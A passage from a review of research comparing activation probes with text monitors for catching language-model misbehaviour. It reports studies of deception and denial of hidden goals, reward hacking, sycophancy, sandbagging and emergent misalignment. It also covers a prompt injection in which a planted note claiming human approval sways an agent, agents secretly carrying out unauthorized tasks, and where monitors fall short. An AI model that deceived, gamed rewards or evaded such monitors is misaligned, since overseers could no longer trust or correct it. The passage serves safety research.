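| R1-Qwen-7B, StrongReject | 22.7 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 53.2 | 52.7 |
| R1-Llama-8B, StrongReject | 25.9 | 52.4 | 58.0 | 61.1 | 54.2 |

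The probe had the highest F1 in every test, but Chan and colleagues treated safe answers as the positive cases. A monitor that called every answer safe would therefore score 42.5 in the first row, barely below ModernBERT's 43.6. F1 also doesn't measure the share of unsafe answers a monitor catches. If precision and recall were equal, the probe's 69.1 would mean that it caught about 88% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 31% of the safe ones, while the best text method would have caught 82% and wrongly flagged 48%. Every request in the test was harmful, so these figures don't measure how often the monitors would flag ordinary requests.

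The probe's lead was also less consistent in the precision-recall results. It was about level with a text method on s1.1-14B and R1-Qwen-7B, and clearly behind one on R1-Llama-8B. For the last two models, the text method was a harm classifier that marked the reasoning as unsafe if any paragraph was unsafe. This classifier ranked cases at least as well as the probe did but had a lower F1, which suggests that its threshold was badly placed for this task. The researchers had fitted the probe to these models' answers, while the harm classifiers had thresholds meant for judging finished responses.

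Seven graduate students in the study attempted the same task on 60 cases. Those who had first seen 100 labeled examples had an average F1 of 0.52, and those who had not averaged 0.57. A probe trained on the same 100 examples did better than both groups and GPT-4.1, which was given the same examples in its prompt. With so few cases, the size of the difference is uncertain. The students said that the reasoning rarely gave a clear sign of the answer and that words such as "illegal" were poor clues. In one example, s1.1 reasoned that it should not help with an illegal task and then gave harmful instructions.

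### Newer text monitors

The text monitors in that study are now old. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on seven reasoning models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Three language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, read the reasoning and predicted whether the response would be harmful. The best of them reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.88, depending on the model judged, compared with 0.93 to 0.97 for probes trained on each model's own behavior.

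This is a large lead, but the comparison favored the probes in two ways. They used activations from both the prompt and the reasoning, whereas the study describes the text monitors as reading the reasoning. Also, the WildGuard classifier produced both the labels used to train the probes and the correct answers in the test. The text monitors weren't trained on WildGuard's labels, so they could score lower just because they used a different definition of harm.

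Another result suggests that the probes were largely recognizing harmful content. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained a second set of probes on labeled texts from existing datasets instead of the models' own responses. They placed each text in a template that asked the model whether the text was harmful, and used the datasets' labels. On five of the seven models, these probes still predicted harmful responses with an AUROC of at least 0.94.

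Probes would be most valuable when the reasoning looks safe but the response is harmful, which happened in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the probes caught only about 40% of these.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to the original one. They used R1-Qwen-7B, one of the models Chan and colleagues tested, and the same three collections of requests. They cut off the model's reasoning at various points, let it continue from each, and labeled the outcomes. Two text monitors, GPT-4.1-nano and the newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, read the request and the partial reasoning. A linear probe used the activation at the cutoff point.

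The probe's F1 for safe answers was about 80 on all three collections, while the text monitors scored between 62 and 69. However, the study reports that only 22% to 31% of this model's answers were unsafe. If the test cases had the same share, a monitor that called every answer safe would have scored between 82 and 88. Balanced accuracy is more useful because it averages the share of safe answers and the share of unsafe answers that a monitor classifies correctly, so guessing scores 50%. The table shows balanced accuracy before and after extra training designed to make the reasoning more informative.

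| Requests | GPT-4.1-nano | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 60.5% → 70.2% | 63.8% → 74.6% | 71.4% → 80.2% |
| StrongReject | 64.1% → 67.4% | 68.1% → 73.4% | 74.1% → 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 61.3% → 66.1% | 64.5% → 69.8% | 68.5% → 73.6% |

Before the extra training, the probe led the better text monitor by 4 to 8 percentage points. This is good evidence that probes can be more accurate than text monitors at the same moment, but the lead is much smaller than the F1 scores suggest. Neither 2026 study used a frontier model as its text monitor. The comparisons also don't establish whether the probes had information missing from the text or just made better use of the information in it.

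The extra training rewarded the model when its answer was more likely given the reasoning that came before it than given other reasoning the model had produced for the same request. It used no safety labels or monitor feedback. Afterward, Qwen3.5 was about as accurate as the probe had been before the training, but the probe also improved and stayed about 4 to 6 points ahead. A developer may therefore be able to improve monitoring by changing the model's reasoning as well as by reading activations.

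### How early is the warning?

To test longer forecasts, Chan and colleagues let s1.1-7B reason for up to 4,000 tokens, or about 240 sentences on average. A probe given 30 to 40 sentences of reasoning predicted the answer 50 sentences later with an F1 of about 50 to 60. With five sentences or fewer, it scored 35 to 40. If about 27% of these answers were safe, as in the shorter test, calling all of them safe would have scored 42.5. The longest forecasts were therefore useful only after a good deal of reasoning, and still far from reliable.

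Probes trained to predict the answer the model would give if it responded immediately did better at these distant forecasts than probes trained specifically for them. This suggests the model's inclination to comply or refuse often stayed the same as it continued to reason. The researchers tested only probes at this stage, so the experiment doesn't show whether activations gave an earlier warning than the text would have.

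In some models, whether the model will refuse seems to be largely settled before any visible reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four open reasoning models on harmful and harmless prompts. A probe on the activation at the first token of the reasoning predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95 across the models. Predictions from the first generated token alone were close to chance in three of the four models. A text monitor that read the whole prompt would have been a much stronger baseline.

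Ri and colleagues then measured how much the outcome could still change. They cut the reasoning at several points and generated eight final answers from each. If *q* is the share of those answers that are refusals, the remaining uncertainty is:

4q(1 − q)

This measure is 1 when half of the answers are refusals and 0 when all the answers agree. After the first 20% of the reasoning, its average was already below 0.2 in every model. If every case had the same *q*, an average of 0.2 would mean that about 95% of the answers agreed.

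The reasoning could still look undecided after this point. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning texts switched at least once between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward compliance, but 71% to 92% of these switches had no statistically significant effect on the final answer. A text monitor that treats each switch as a change in the likely answer would therefore often be wrong, which fits the difficulty the graduate students reported.

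Other results show more benefit from waiting. In the models that Chan and colleagues tested with different reasoning lengths, F1 rose from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also found that forecasts of harmful responses improved gradually as the probes saw more of the reasoning. Their best probes combined activations from all the tokens so far. Scores from single tokens were too unstable for a running alarm, changing by an average of 0.26 on a 0-to-1 scale from one token to the next.

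Text monitors can also work during generation. *SFCoT* (2026) describes a system that checks each reasoning step for unsafe wording, unsafe meaning and policy violations, and stops the model if a step scores badly. To show that activations give earlier warning, researchers therefore need to compare them with a text monitor that runs continuously, rather than one that checks only the finished response.

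### Reward hacking during generation

Researchers have tried similar methods on reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way its work is scored instead of doing the task properly, for example by filling an answer with keywords that a grader looks for. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained versions of three models on data containing between 0% and 100% reward hacking examples. They trained a monitor on sparse autoencoder features to distinguish the 0% version from the 100% version. The monitor scored every token, and they averaged the scores.

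The study tested the monitor on model versions it had not been trained on, with 5%, 10%, 50% and 90% hacking examples. GPT-4o read the finished answers and decided which ones were reward hacking, and the monitor's F1 against those verdicts was between 0.76 and 0.95. The monitor had learned only which version of a model produced an activation, so this is encouraging evidence that it detected something related to the behavior itself. But because GPT-4o's verdicts were the criterion, the study can't show that activations were more accurate than a text monitor.

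The F1 scores also came from complete answers, so they measure detection rather than forecasting. Wilhelm and colleagues also tracked the monitor's score as the models reasoned. In Llama the score started high and then declined, while in Qwen it rose toward the end. Falcon's pattern depended on how much reward hacking its training data contained. A threshold that gives early warning on one model might therefore give late warning on another. The researchers did not report how well the score at each moment predicted the final verdict, which would be necessary to show that the monitor gives early warning.

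### Lower cost in production

The strongest evidence that probes have a practical advantage concerns how little compute they need. Cunningham and colleagues also compared a probe alone with two text monitors on the same attempts to extract information about weapons of mass destruction. When all three were set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe missed fewer attacks than the smaller text monitor and almost matched the larger one, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

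Training a probe for use during generation poses a particular problem, because the labels describe whole conversations. Two conversations may begin in the same harmless way and only one turn harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for the shared opening toward 50%. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by giving each token *t* a weight in the training penalty:

w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s)

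Here z_t is the probe's raw score, averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and the sum covers all tokens in the conversation. A token with a score of −4 counts about a thousandth as much as one with a score of 3. The probe is therefore penalized little for giving the harmless opening a low score, but heavily for a confident false alarm.

This is a sensible way to train a monitor that blocks harmful text, but the probe learns to flag a response only once there is evidence of harm, rather than to predict that a harmless opening will turn harmful. The test also counted an attack as stopped if the monitor flagged it at any point during the response, so a late warning counted as much as an early one.

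Anthropic combined a probe with a text monitor for use on real traffic. The probe checks every conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5%, to the text monitor, which is made from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. The table compares this system with three earlier ones that used only text monitors. A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

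| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate monitors for prompts and responses | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One monitor for the whole conversation | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small monitor, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and text monitor | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

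The system with the probe cost about an eighth as much as the cheapest system without one. Most of the saving came from replacing the small text monitor, which accounted for about 77% of the cost of the system without a probe. Removing that monitor would lower the cost to about 6.4, and sending 5.5% of conversations to the larger monitor instead of about 10% would lower it further to the reported 3.5.

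The evidence that the new system is also more secure is weaker. If attackers found vulnerabilities at the same rate as in the system with two text monitors, they would find about 1.7 on average in 198,000 attempts and would have a 48% chance of finding one or none. The two systems also protected different Claude models.

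## What do activations add to a good reading of the transcript?

Probes can save money even if they detect nothing that a text monitor would miss. It is harder to establish whether activations also contain extra information, because they encode the text the model has processed, often in detail. A probe may predict behavior well only because it detects something in a request's wording that another model could find by reading the request.

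*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) argues that an internal monitor can, in principle, outperform a perfect reader of the transcript only on questions that the transcript leaves open. A transcript shows whether a response contains instructions for making a weapon, for example, but it may not show whether the model believes its own answer. Gao's argument that an ideal observer could recompute every activation doesn't rule out this advantage, because a text monitor normally has the transcript but not the model that produced it.

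Researchers test for extra information by changing what the probe reads while still training it to predict the original model's behavior. They use three main controls:

- Another model's activations: a different model processes the same text, and the probe reads that model's activations.
- A paraphrase: the original model processes a reworded version of the text.
- A replay: the original model processes the same words in a changed context, for instance as the record of a past conversation.

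If a probe predicts just as well under a control, its accuracy didn't depend on whatever the control removed. Switching to another model removes everything specific to the original model, while a paraphrase or a replay removes only the original computation, much of which the model may repeat when it reads the text again. A probe that predicts just as well on a replay therefore doesn't show that a probe on a different model could do the same.

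### Predicting whether an answer will be correct

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared probes trained on a model's own activations with probes trained on other models' activations, to see how well each predicted whether the model would answer a question correctly. Each probe used only the activation at the question's last token. The study covered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems.

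On the full datasets, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage. In mathematics, probes on another model predicted the original model's success just as well, and so did probes on a sentence-embedding model, which doesn't answer questions. On factual questions, probes on another model did about as well for two of the three models.

The researchers suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a difference. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. Activations that predict whether Gemma can recall a fact will therefore usually also predict whether Llama can. To correct for this, the researchers trained the probes on all the questions but tested them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations then did about 5% better than another model's,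 for every model on every factual dataset, but still had no advantage in mathematics. The advantage on facts grew in the later layers, which would make sense if models differ mainly in which facts they can retrieve.

Mishra and colleagues used the same idea to compare refusals between pairs of models. This kind of test is good for finding out whether model-specific information exists, but it probably exaggerates how useful that information is. Exactly one of Gemma and Llama succeeds on each of these questions, so any sign in Gemma's activations that Gemma will succeed points to the wrong conclusion about Llama. The test therefore penalizes predictions from the other model's activations as well as rewarding predictions from the model's own. On an ordinary mix of questions, where most developers would use a probe, the gap between the two was small or absent.

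Whether an answer is correct is also a different question from whether it is harmful. A model usually gets a trivia question wrong because it lacks a fact, but it may answer a harmful request because of its training, the wording of the request or the system prompt. The result on facts is perhaps most relevant to lying, where it matters what a particular model can recall.

### Sycophancy and prompt injection

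Oldfield and colleagues studied behavior closer to misconduct. One of their tests concerned sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear:

1. They gave a model a personal story from an online forum and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. The model had to choose between two answers, without any visible reasoning.
2. They asked again, adding a hint from the user that favored one of the answers.
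3. They kept the cases in which the model gave the favored answer after the hint. A case was positive if the model had answered differently without the hint.
4. They trained a monitor to identify the positive cases from the conversation with the hint.

The monitor was a small set of extra weights that the researchers switched on only after the conversation had ended. It could use everything the model had already computed without changing any of it. The researchers trained one monitor on the original computations and three more on altered versions of the conversation. In the first version, another model had paraphrased the story. In the second, the whole conversation was quoted word for word in a single user message. The third kept the original format but added a note in the system prompt that the conversation was a replay.

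The table gives the AUROC of each method and of two simpler ones. One is to ask the untrained model whether the hint had changed its answer, and the other is a score called the logit margin.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Logit margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Monitor, paraphrased story | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
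| Monitor, single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, replay prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, original computations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original computations' largest gain over the strongest control was 0.014, on Qwen3-32B. This gain was small but not meaningless, reducing the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order from about 4% to about 3%. On Gemma-4-12B, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The paraphrase did much worse, trailing by 0.067 to 0.102. Exact wording evidently matters a lot in borderline moral questions, but a text monitor would normally have it too.

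The logit margin uses only the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible answers:

margin = log p(other answer) − log p(favored answer)

The margin is about −0.2 if the model gave the favored answer a probability of 55% and the other answer 45%, and about −4.6 if the probabilities were 99% and 1%. If the margin is near zero, the hint may have changed the answer. If it is very negative, the model would probably have given the same answer without the hint. This subtraction requires no training or access to activations, yet on Qwen3-32B it came within 0.013 of the trained monitor. As with the probability that a reply will open with a refusal, much of the useful information was in the model's next-word probabilities.

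Every method did worse on cases where paraphrasing the story changed whether the hint made a difference, which made up 13% to 17% of the test cases, depending on the model. The AUROC of the logit margin was up to 0.275 lower on these cases than on the others. The monitor with the original computations had the highest average on all four models, and its lead was often larger than it was overall. So the original computations seem to help most when the model's decision is sensitive to small changes. However, a developer could not identify these cases in advance, because that requires knowing how the model answered without the hint.

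Oldfield and colleagues also tested prompt injection. An agent had to decide whether to accept a proposed software change, and the material it retrieved contained a planted note saying that a human had already approved the change. The monitor predicted whether the agent would have rejected the change without the note. In both models, the original computations again did slightly better on average than all three altered versions. On Gemma-4-12B, however, the logit margin did better than the monitor, possibly because only about 2,600 training examples were available for that model.

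On Qwen3-14B, the original computations also helped a monitor that saw only the conversation without the hint to forecast whether adding the hint would change the model's answer.

All these controls used the target model, so they don't show how well a separate text monitor would have done. The two-answer format also suits the logit margin unusually well. When an agent works for hours and misbehaves through a series of small steps, there is no single pair of words to compare.

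### Can a model judge itself better than another model can?

Emergent differences between models should show up if one model judges its own conduct and another model tries to judge that same conduct. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes such a test with Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers added a new role, the observer, to the model and trained it to answer questions about the assistant's behavior, then checked its answers against what the assistant did. Because the observer is part of the same model, it has direct access to the assistant's activations.

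On evaluations that included sycophancy, lying under pressure and reward hacking, the observer had a mean AUROC of 0.907. Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen, scored only 0.684 and 0.647.

A capable outside model with no special training scored 0.828 just by reading the transcripts, far above the two larger models that had been trained. Their training evidently failed to make them good judges, so the observer's lead of more than 0.2 over them can't measure what activations add. The observer's lead over the outside model, 0.907 to 0.828, is more informative, though the observer had training as well as access to activations. When the observer and a text monitor, GLM-5.3, could both reason before giving a probability, they scored almost the same, at 0.823 and 0.822. The reward hacking evaluation had only 40 cases.

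*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model already works with its own kind of activations, while another model first has to learn to interpret them. A model's advantage in explaining its own activations could therefore also come from this compatibility, without any special self-knowledge. The compatibility may still make a same-model monitor easier to train.

Studies disagree about whether models have an advantage in predicting themselves. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behavior and each other's. Each model learned to predict the other's behavior as accurately as the other predicted its own. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, also trained models to predict themselves better, but found no consistent sign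 that the improvement depended on the models having special access to themselves.

By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own behavior helped outside predictors more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage may come from reasoning that the other models could not read, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning. These studies all measure what models write about themselves, so they are only indirect evidence about probes.

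Karvonen and colleagues also tested activations more directly. They first collected odd behavior that models showed on ordinary prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min," but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b." They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original transcript and asked it to predict whether a proposed edit like this one would change the behavior.

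In some runs, Opus could also use one of three tools for reading the target model's activations. An activation oracle answers questions about activations, a natural language autoencoder describes them in sentences, and a sparse autoencoder lists their active features. None of the three made predictions more accurate than the transcript alone, whether the predictor was Opus or a model from OpenAI or Google. The tools influenced the predictions, but missing or misleading information in some cases offset helpful information in others. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the odd behavior, but explicitly connected them as cause and effect in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered.

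An experiment by Denamganaï suggests why descriptions of activations can mislead. In all 320 comparisons, a natural language autoencoder's description of an activation matched that activation better than a description of a different one did. But when Denamganaï compared each true description with a fluent version containing one false claim, the true one matched better in only 60% of 35 comparisons, which is not clearly better than chance. So a description can identify the right conversation and still be unreliable about the detail a monitor needs. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that a model given only the input text matched or beat tools that put activations into words, on tests that had seemed to show what those tools could extract.

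However, Karvonen and colleagues' test favored the transcript. Each behavior had a cause that an edit to the prompt could remove, so a reader could see the cause in the text. Deception is a better test of internal measures because a lie can leave the reader no visible clue.

### Adding deception probes to text monitors

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai et al., 2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using simple examples of honest and deceptive behavior, and tested them in more realistic situations, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of unrelated conversations, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

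The reported catch rate was too high. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found a problem in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the rate to 73.2% but didn't affect the AUROC figures. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already concluded that the probes were promising but not yet reliable enough to be a robust defense.

A high AUROC also doesn't show how much a probe adds to a text monitor. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) measured this by comparing monitors that had a probe's score for each token with monitors that had only the text. The paper described the improvements from existing probes as "weak but encouraging."

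A contest in July 2026 had similar results. Nineteen teams built lie detectors for three families of models, including versions trained to lie in different styles. In one track, detectors could read and question the suspect model and consult a smaller model as a judge. In the other, they could also use the suspect model's activations and word probabilities. EleutherAI, a research group that led for most of the month, reached a mean AUROC of 0.926 without internal access and 0.945 with it. The team that overtook EleutherAI on the last day reached about 0.95 without internal access and 0.97 with it.

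Only part of the gain of about 0.02 came from probes. EleutherAI's internal detector was mostly its text detector, with two additions. The first prompted the suspect model to say whether its reply had been honest and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no." The second was a linear probe, used only when the conversation involved tools and contained no factual claims to check. All these scores may be somewhat too high because they come from validation data on which teams could test repeatedly.

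The text detector worked partly because the judge could check facts for itself. EleutherAI used 120 trivia questions to test how much this could help. Gemma 3 27B had always answered half of them correctly and had always got the other half wrong. The researchers paired every question with the same reply, in which Gemma said it did not know the answer. This was a lie for the questions it had always answered correctly, but the wording could not show which replies were lies. Three judges still distinguished the lies with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether one judge, Qwen 3.5 9B, could answer the question correctly predicted the lies better, with an AUROC of about 0.82.

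Models learn from much of the same text, so a judge that knows a fact can guess that the suspect model knows it too. A fair text baseline therefore includes the judge's knowledge, which may help even when the transcript alone doesn't show whether a statement is a lie. That knowledge should help less with secrets that only one model has learned, or when the suspect model knows much more than the judge.

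### Different lies, different signals

EleutherAI also ran five linear probes on its broader collection of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets but significantly worse than chance on at least one other, where it tended to give honest replies higher deception scores than lies. On datasets like these, the probe's scores would push a text monitor that relied on them toward the wrong answer.

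*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) investigated why probes vary so much. It built on one of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' training methods, in which a model processes the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, and the probe learns to tell the two apart. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instructions, statements, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and no other factor accounted for more than 3%. The instructions were about as important in Llama-3.3-70B.

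On ten deception datasets, a probe trained on the original instructions had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best general-purpose probe, chosen using separate data, scored 0.721. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset from a list of deception types raised the mean to 0.797. The biggest improvement was on a dataset in which models contradict known facts under pressure. The original probe scored 0.374 there, worse than guessing, while one trained on instructions about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

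The researchers chose the matched probes after seeing the results, so 0.797 is closer to an upper limit than to the score a developer should expect. Tests on artificial data suggest that a developer who knows the type of deception in advance could get some of this benefit. Probes trained on examples from the dataset they were tested on were nearly perfect for nine of the ten datasets, so the main difficulty is detecting kinds of deception that the training examples did not cover.

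Lies that come from training appear to be especially hard to detect. Cooney and colleagues compared models that followed an instruction to lie with 13 models they had trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. On the instructed lies, two kinds of probe and a classifier based on word probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained lies, the medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A text monitor that read the models' reasoning reached 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had used the reasoning to verify that the models held the hidden beliefs, which gave this monitor an advantage.

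### If the text becomes less informative

Part of the case for internal measures concerns future models. Text monitors currently benefit from models that write out much of their reasoning. Oldfield and colleagues note that later models may reason less transparently or may not write any intermediate reasoning. A text monitor might also be too weak to follow a much more capable model. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), the deception team at the research organization FAR.AI argues that strategic lying requires a model to keep track of the truth it is hiding, so some trace of that truth should remain in its activations. The team acknowledges that a simple probe may generalize less well than a language model with broad world knowledge.

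*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a later FAR.AI study, tried to overcome that weakness with more varied training data. The researchers assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, labeled by whether the model said something it had reason to believe was false. They trained simple probes and larger ones that combine information from many layers and tokens. To use a probe on an agent, they added a question after each action, such as whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for. They then compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No."

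The agents worked on ordinary computer tasks, and some also had instructions to carry out a hidden harmful or unauthorized task. The best probes identified the steps that served the hidden task with AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two collections of tasks. The strongest text monitors, which read the agents' actions but not their reasoning, scored 0.977 and 0.976. The probes' lead was larger at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-alarm rate on Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of these steps than a text monitor based on Kimi K3.

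This is much better evidence for probes than the earlier studies provide, because the agents' tasks differed greatly from the training data. Performance was also still improving when the researchers ran out of training data, and was generally higher on larger models. But the text monitors weren't given the agents' system prompts or reasoning, so some of the probes' lead may come from instructions that a text monitor could also have read. Monitors based on leading commercial models did poorly because their providers blocked many of the requests, so the study doesn't show how a probe compares with the best available text monitor.

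Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a probe on lies that could not be detected from the transcript. Two versions of a model gave the same denial of a hidden goal, but the denial was true for only one of them. With the reasoning removed, the probe separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.995. A text monitor that saw only the denials could not have distinguished them, so the activations clearly contained information that was missing from the text.

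Results across eight models with hidden goals were more mixed. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.90 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for one that had learned to do badly in mathematics. The researchers suggest that this model may not have believed it had the goal when they asked. They also used the models' private reasoning to decide which denials to include, so the test may have left out lies that the models never acknowledged there.

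A much simpler measure did about as well as the probe on these models. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This comparison had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The probabilities could reveal a lie even when the model's written answer denied it. A developer with access to the model's word probabilities may therefore be able to get much of the benefit without a probe.

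## Can internal measures reveal that a model as a whole will misbehave?

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know how the model will behave across millions of conversations, most of which tests have not covered. An audit for this purpose evaluates the model as a whole rather than a single request or reply. Internal measures could help if training changes a model's activations before it visibly changes what the model writes.

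Researchers have looked for such changes mainly in models with emergent misalignment, a side effect of fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples). In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Fine-tuning on bad advice can have the same effect. A copy of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when researchers asked it for quick ways to make money.

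### The "toxic persona" feature

That example comes from an OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which searched for the cause inside the model. The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct or incorrect material about health, law, car maintenance, code and other subjects. To measure misalignment, they used 44 prompts, including one that asked what the model would do as ruler of the world. An automated grader counted answers that showed malicious intent toward people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. They then compared the models' activations before and after fine-tuning:

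1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer.
2. They ran the 44 prompts through the original model and the fine-tuned copies, and measured how much the average strength of each feature had changed.
3. They took the 1,000 features that had risen most in the misaligned copies and added each one to the original model's activations, to see whether it caused misaligned answers.
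4. They kept the ten features that most strongly caused misalignment when added to the original model and reduced it when subtracted from the misaligned copies.

The strongest of the ten features was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it "toxic persona". The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned copies from the aligned ones.

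The researchers then varied the share of bad examples in training sets of 6,000. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. But the toxic persona feature's activation had already risen substantially with 5% bad examples, when the misalignment score was still 0%.

This is the best-known evidence that an internal measure can give a warning before an output test does. However, the warning came at a lower share of bad data, not at an earlier time, because each mixture produced a separate model. The researchers did not show that the 5% model later misbehaved on the test, so the warning could have been a false alarm about that model. The feature did correctly indicate that more of this kind of training data would cause misalignment, which would help a developer decide whether to clean a dataset.

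The test could also have been too small. If a model gives 1,000 answers and none is misaligned, its true rate of misalignment could still be as high as 0.3%. The 5% model may have misbehaved too rarely for the test to detect. Sampling many more answers would help settle the question.

A second experiment gives somewhat better evidence. A model trained to cheat on coding problems also scored 0% on the misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than before training. Other tests showed that such training increased deception and sabotage of oversight. The feature therefore responded to a kind of misconduct that the main test missed, although other output tests were needed to confirm it.

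Wang and colleagues also chose the feature using misbehavior they already knew about, and the models it separated perfectly included the ones they had used to choose it. To test whether an auditor could find the feature without this knowledge, they repeated the second step using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature was among the 100 features that rose most, as were three related to sarcasm. An auditor would still have to recognize which of the 100 mattered. The researchers acknowledge that this was a relatively easy case because the fine-tuning was brief and the misbehavior was obvious.

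### Following a model through fine-tuning

Anthropic's persona vectors, also from 2025, offer a simpler way to track such changes. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as being evil, and then to suppress it. The difference in activations between the two cases gives a direction for the trait, and movement along this direction predicted how fine-tuning changed the model's personality. The method doesn't require a misbehaving model to start from, but the auditor must decide which traits to look for. It can also miss a direction that exists. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports one that the standard procedure missed but that was recovered by borrowing it from a related fine-tuned model.

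To find out whether activations change before behavior does, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, followed four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters through training. They used directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction:

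Δs = (h_now − h_start) · d

Here h_now and h_start are the average activations now and before fine-tuning, and *d* is the direction for the trait. The researchers trained a monitor on four datasets, using the seven movements to estimate the share of misaligned answers. They then tested it on three other datasets and counted a model as dangerous at any point where more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The table compares this monitor with three simpler ones.

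| What the monitor used | Dangerous points missed | Safe points flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement along seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Movement along one "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Total size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss (the model's error on its training data) | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The monitor was accurate but rarely gave early warning. Of the 24 training runs that became dangerous, it flagged four before the behavioral test did, 16 at the same point and four later. Its average lead was 0.4 training steps. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly as a check that takes little compute, for deciding when to run the full behavioral test.

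The good results also depended on knowing the model's history. When training began from an already misaligned model, the monitor failed to detect the problem, and recalibrating it did not make it reliable. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous point before the researchers recalibrated it on that model and 16.4% afterward. A developer can calibrate a monitor during its own training runs, but calibration is much harder for an outside auditor who receives only the finished model.

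### Forecasts from the training data

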